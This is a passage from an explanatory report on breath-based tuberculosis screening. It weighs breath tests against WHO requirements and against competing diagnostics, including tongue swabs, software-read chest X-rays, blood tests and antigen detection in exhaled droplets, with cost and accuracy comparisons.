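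WHO allows screening programmes to send samples to a central laboratory if the samples travel well and the instrument handles large batches efficiently. The Botswana method meets neither condition. Staff have to keep the bags cold, analyse them on the same day and expose the fibre for a set time, whereas WHO wants little preparation at the place of collection and no strict timing.

Fasting is another obstacle. The Botswana group took samples before participants had eaten, and six of the 19 studies in the review restricted food or smoking. A clinic could ask people to come back the next morning before eating, but some would not return. Researchers could instead train the classifier on breath from people who have eaten, smoked and taken medicine as usual, but this would probably require many more participants.

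#### Power, staff and calibration

A screening device should work at up to 40 °C and 70% humidity and keep running when the mains power fails. A health worker should be able to learn to use it in a day. A GC-MS instrument is far from meeting these requirements.

WHO also wants a screening device to run for a year, or for more than 20,000 tests, before it needs maintenance or calibration. In the COPD study described earlier, a breath model stopped working within six months. A laboratory can correct for drift in a device's readings by regularly measuring a gas mixture of known composition, but a village clinic would need a device that does this automatically.

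#### What an electronic nose would solve

The electronic nose that Mpolokang and colleagues hope to build would remove most of the practical obstacles, although it could not use the 10-to-30-minute window because it would have no column. The hand-held device that Bijker, Smith and colleagues tested in Kenya shows that suitable hardware already exists. But neither that device nor the similar one tested in Indonesia and Paraguay was accurate enough in people with symptoms.

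The group's own compounds may not be easy to detect either, because decane and tridecane react with little at room temperature. Sensors also age, and two from the same production line can respond slightly differently. A manufacturer would have to show that a classifier trained on one device also works on the others it makes.

Adão‐Araújo and colleagues note that most breath devices have been studied at only one site, whereas the sputum tests Truenat and TB-LAMP went through trials in several countries before WHO endorsed them.

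### The alternatives in late 2026

#### Swabs

Another sputum-free test reached clinics while breath tests were still in pilot studies. On 24 March 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it recommends portable DNA tests that work on swabs. It advises health workers to use sputum if they can get it and otherwise to swab the tongue. The first such test comes from the Chinese company Pluslife. One small machine shakes and heats the swab sample to break open the bacteria, and a second copies and detects their DNA.

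WHO's *Near point-of-care nucleic acid amplification tests* reports a pooled sensitivity of 76.4% and a specificity of 99.2% for tongue swabs, from six studies with 3,335 participants in ten countries. Both figures meet the 2024 minimums. Sputum swabs had a specificity of 97.6%, slightly below the required 98%, but WHO still recommended them. A breath test that narrowly missed a threshold might therefore be recommended if it had other advantages.

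According to *Near point-of-care tests for tuberculosis* (2026), a factsheet from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the two machines cost $335 together and each test card costs $3.60. Results take 25 minutes, and the detector can run on a USB power bank.

At these prices, a $3 breath test would save little money. Screening 1,000 people at 1% prevalence, then using a card for each of the 79 positives, would cost about $3,280, compared with $3,600 for giving everyone a card. At WHO's ideal price of $1 per breath test, the total would fall to about $1,280. These totals leave out staff time. Including it would favour a breath test that is faster than the swab detector, which handles one sample at a time.

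Swabs have weaknesses that a good breath test could avoid. *Long a dream, it's now real* (Daniel, 2026) reports that the Pluslife test met WHO's accuracy targets in a study of almost 1,400 people with symptoms in seven countries. But Lucica Ditiu, head of the Stop TB Partnership, told Daniel that the test may miss early disease, when there are fewer bacteria. It also can't detect drug resistance, although MSF says a card for rifampicin resistance is in development. Most of the evidence comes from people who could produce sputum, and WHO has no data on tongue swabs in children, so its recommendation does not cover children.

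These gaps are where breath researchers hope to help, but their own evidence on drug resistance and on children is thin too.

#### X-rays read by software

A breath test for screening would compete mainly with the chest X-ray. WHO says X-ray has the best demonstrated sensitivity of the available screening tools, and recommends software to read the images of people aged 15 and over. With this software, a portable X-ray machine and a laptop, health workers can screen a village without a radiologist and find TB in people who feel well. WHO's recommended screening tests also include rapid molecular tests and, for people with HIV, a blood test for inflammation, but no breath test.

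A breath test could still work alongside X-rays. A $2 test with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity would spare nearly 600 of every 1,000 people an X-ray. This is the easiest way to meet WHO's screening profile, but the combination will perform as the model predicts only if the two tests' errors are largely independent. If both tests miss the same patients with early disease, the X-ray will miss few additional patients, but if both flag the same people with scars or pneumonia, it will rule out fewer false alarms.

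Portable ultrasound and digital stethoscopes need no sample, and Treatment Action Group's *Pipeline Report 2024* (2025) puts their sensitivity at 70% to 91%.

#### Blood

ADLM's *New blood test for tuberculosis could reduce the spread* (2026) says that a simple blood test could identify TB accurately. The study was presented on 28 July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine. The test competes with breath tests for patients who can't produce sputum. WHO counts blood from a finger prick as an easy sample, so a test that needs only a drop would have an advantage over one that needs blood from a vein. A conference result is much weaker evidence than the multi-country evidence for swabs.

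#### Droplets in breath

Breath also carries droplets from the lining of the airways, which can contain pieces of the bacteria. In *A Mycobacterium tuberculosis fingerprint in human breath allows tuberculosis detection* (2022), Mosquera-Restrepo, Zuberogoïtia and colleagues cooled breath from people in Colombia into a liquid and used an antibody to test it for lipoarabinomannan, a large molecule from the bacterium's cell wall. The test had a sensitivity of 93.4% and a specificity of 100% in 46 TB patients and 45 controls.

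The controls included 15 people with bacterial pneumonia. The test detected TB in patients whose smears and cultures were negative. A molecule from the bacterium is also far less likely than decane to come from paraffin or ward air.

The researchers chose the study's cut-off using the same people they tested it on, which can overstate accuracy, although specificity fell only to 98% in cross-validation. They excluded smokers and people with HIV, diabetes or earlier TB. A chemical measurement confirmed that the molecule was present, but the amounts it gave agreed only weakly with those measured using the antibody. Each participant had to breathe into the collector for 15 minutes, and the laboratory then freeze-dried the sample to concentrate it.

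The team followed six children during treatment. The level of the molecule fell in five of them. It did not fall in the sixth, whose treatment failed, but one child is far too few to show that the test can reliably detect treatment failure.

Other researchers capture the droplets without condensing the breath. The review by Adão‐Araújo and colleagues includes a South African study of fats and other heavy molecules in exhaled particles from 99 adults, and a search for bacterial DNA in the breath of ten children in Germany and Moldova.
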